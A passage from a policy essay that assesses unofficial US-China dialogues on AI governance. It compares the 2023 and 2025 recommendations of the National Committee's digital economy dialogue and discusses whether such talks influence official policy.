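The National Committee's dialogue on the digital economy, which it runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund, gives a better view of what unofficial groups can produce. It publishes joint recommendations. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the Americans in 2023 and 2025, and Xu Lin, chairman of the Green Fund, led the Chinese. Webster and Paul Triolo attended both times. Sacks is on neither year's delegation list, so the recommendations should not be attributed to her.

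The delegates met in Suzhou on 9 and 10 December 2023 and in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Their main proposals on AI, from the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2023) and its 2025 counterpart, were:

| Subject | December 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A regularly updated glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese | Common ground on "safety" and "security" |
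| Dialogue | Official talks before the May 2024 AI summit, and a Track 1.5 process | Official talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on testing |
| Loss of control | No specific proposal | A high-level dialogue among leading labs and safety experts |
| AI chips | No export restrictions based on national security | Permits for chips with uses that don't affect national security |
| Cyberattacks | No specific proposal | No attacks on each other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure |
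| Joint work | "Green lanes" for companies in healthcare, climate and ordinary business | Joint research in healthcare, biotechnology and green technology |

In 2023 the delegates mainly wanted to let companies keep working together. They wanted the governments to agree on which data could cross the border and to review models for unacceptable risks. By 2025 they were more worried about the technology itself, and wrote that fast progress, especially in AI agents, made talks urgent. They had also come to expect that the United States would keep most of its restrictions on advanced chips.

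Their most practical proposal in 2025 was to make the two countries' test methods compatible, since they thought uniform safety standards were too much to expect soon. An American specialist could then understand a Chinese laboratory's results, and vice versa, without either country adopting the other's rules.

Some official steps followed. The Geneva talks took place a week before the AI summit in Seoul, as the delegates had asked. But Biden and Xi had already promised talks more than three weeks before the Suzhou meeting, so the delegates could at most have influenced the schedule. They asked again for official talks on AI safety in October 2025, and the governments agreed to a dialogue eleven months later. By then, the hacking abilities of new models had given American officials a pressing reason of their own to talk.

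Other recommendations had less success. The delegates wanted the loss-of-control dialogue kept free of pressure from the wider relationship, but the first official AI session in 2026 took place inside trade negotiations. They had also called for a shared glossary, but the two governments used different names for the technology when they announced their new dialogue. The 2025 group also wanted Track II formally linked to official talks during 2026, but no announcement of such a link was found.

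### Do unofficial talks achieve anything?

Ryan Hass, a former White House official who works with Edelman on the Brookings dialogue, says he has heard scepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it. The obvious complaint is that the participants can't promise anything. Edelman replies that this makes the talks useful, because people can explore where policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". That is a fair answer to anyone who expects a treaty, but it also leaves governments free to ignore the ideas that come out of the talks.

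Another worry is that Chinese delegates will only repeat the official line. Lucero offers some evidence for this, writing that few Chinese experts have dared to contradict national policy since the country's crackdown on its technology companies in 2021 and 2022. He adds that they still argue constantly among themselves, though not usually in public, which is a reason to talk to them in private. In the 2025 agreement, the Chinese side acknowledged that their country's retaliatory limits on rare earth exports could reduce its market share, a small sign that delegates can depart from the official line. Even delegates who never do so can help Americans learn what the official position is.

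Perhaps more importantly, the same people keep turning up. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua was in the digital economy delegation in October 2025 and in Los Angeles with Sacks three weeks later, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *2025 U.S.-China People's Dialogue* (2026). She also appeared with Edelman in Geneva in 2026 to discuss the Brookings dialogue. Familiarity helps people speak frankly, but the overlap means twelve dialogues may represent far fewer than twelve separate sets of opinions. The American delegations to the digital economy talks included nobody from a leading AI laboratory in either year, and the 2025 group recommended bringing in AI companies.

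Including more technical experts would increase the risk of giving away know-how. To compare tests for dangerous abilities, each side has to describe what it looks for, and a good description might also help the other side build a more powerful model. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposes choosing subjects that carry little such risk. The boundaries are hard to draw, though. The 2025 delegates put biotechnology among the areas that don't affect national security, while Edelman lists AI-assisted bioterrorism among the dangers that worry both countries.

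Influence on policy is the hardest thing to show, even for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which has run longer than most. It began in October 2019, and its largely stable teams had met eleven times by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025). China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls it the most durable channel and argues that research contacts on AI survived Trump's return because, unlike climate cooperation, they had never depended on sponsorship from national leaders.

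Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings dialogue with helping to prepare for the official talks in Geneva. Yet Hass, who knows the dialogue from the inside, calls those official talks "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. If the unofficial teams had spent nearly five years on preparation, the officials seem to have made poor use of it. Hass also says that progress in the Brookings talks has been very uneven, with some meetings that seemed to go nowhere before a sudden advance. That may be true, but it makes it hard to tell whether a stalled dialogue has failed or will still make progress.

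People on the Chinese side have the same doubts. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance recorded a discussion with an Alibaba researcher that covered, among other topics, whether Track II dialogues are empty talk.

Lucero's best example of success is fentanyl. He writes that unofficial dialogues and police cooperation began to yield results against Chinese fentanyl factories after Biden raised the problem with Xi and the governments reached a political agreement. If AI follows the same pattern, with specialists helping to carry out what leaders have agreed, unofficial groups may be more useful now than they were during the two years of silence, because the governments have promised to warn each other about AI incidents without saying publicly what counts as one.
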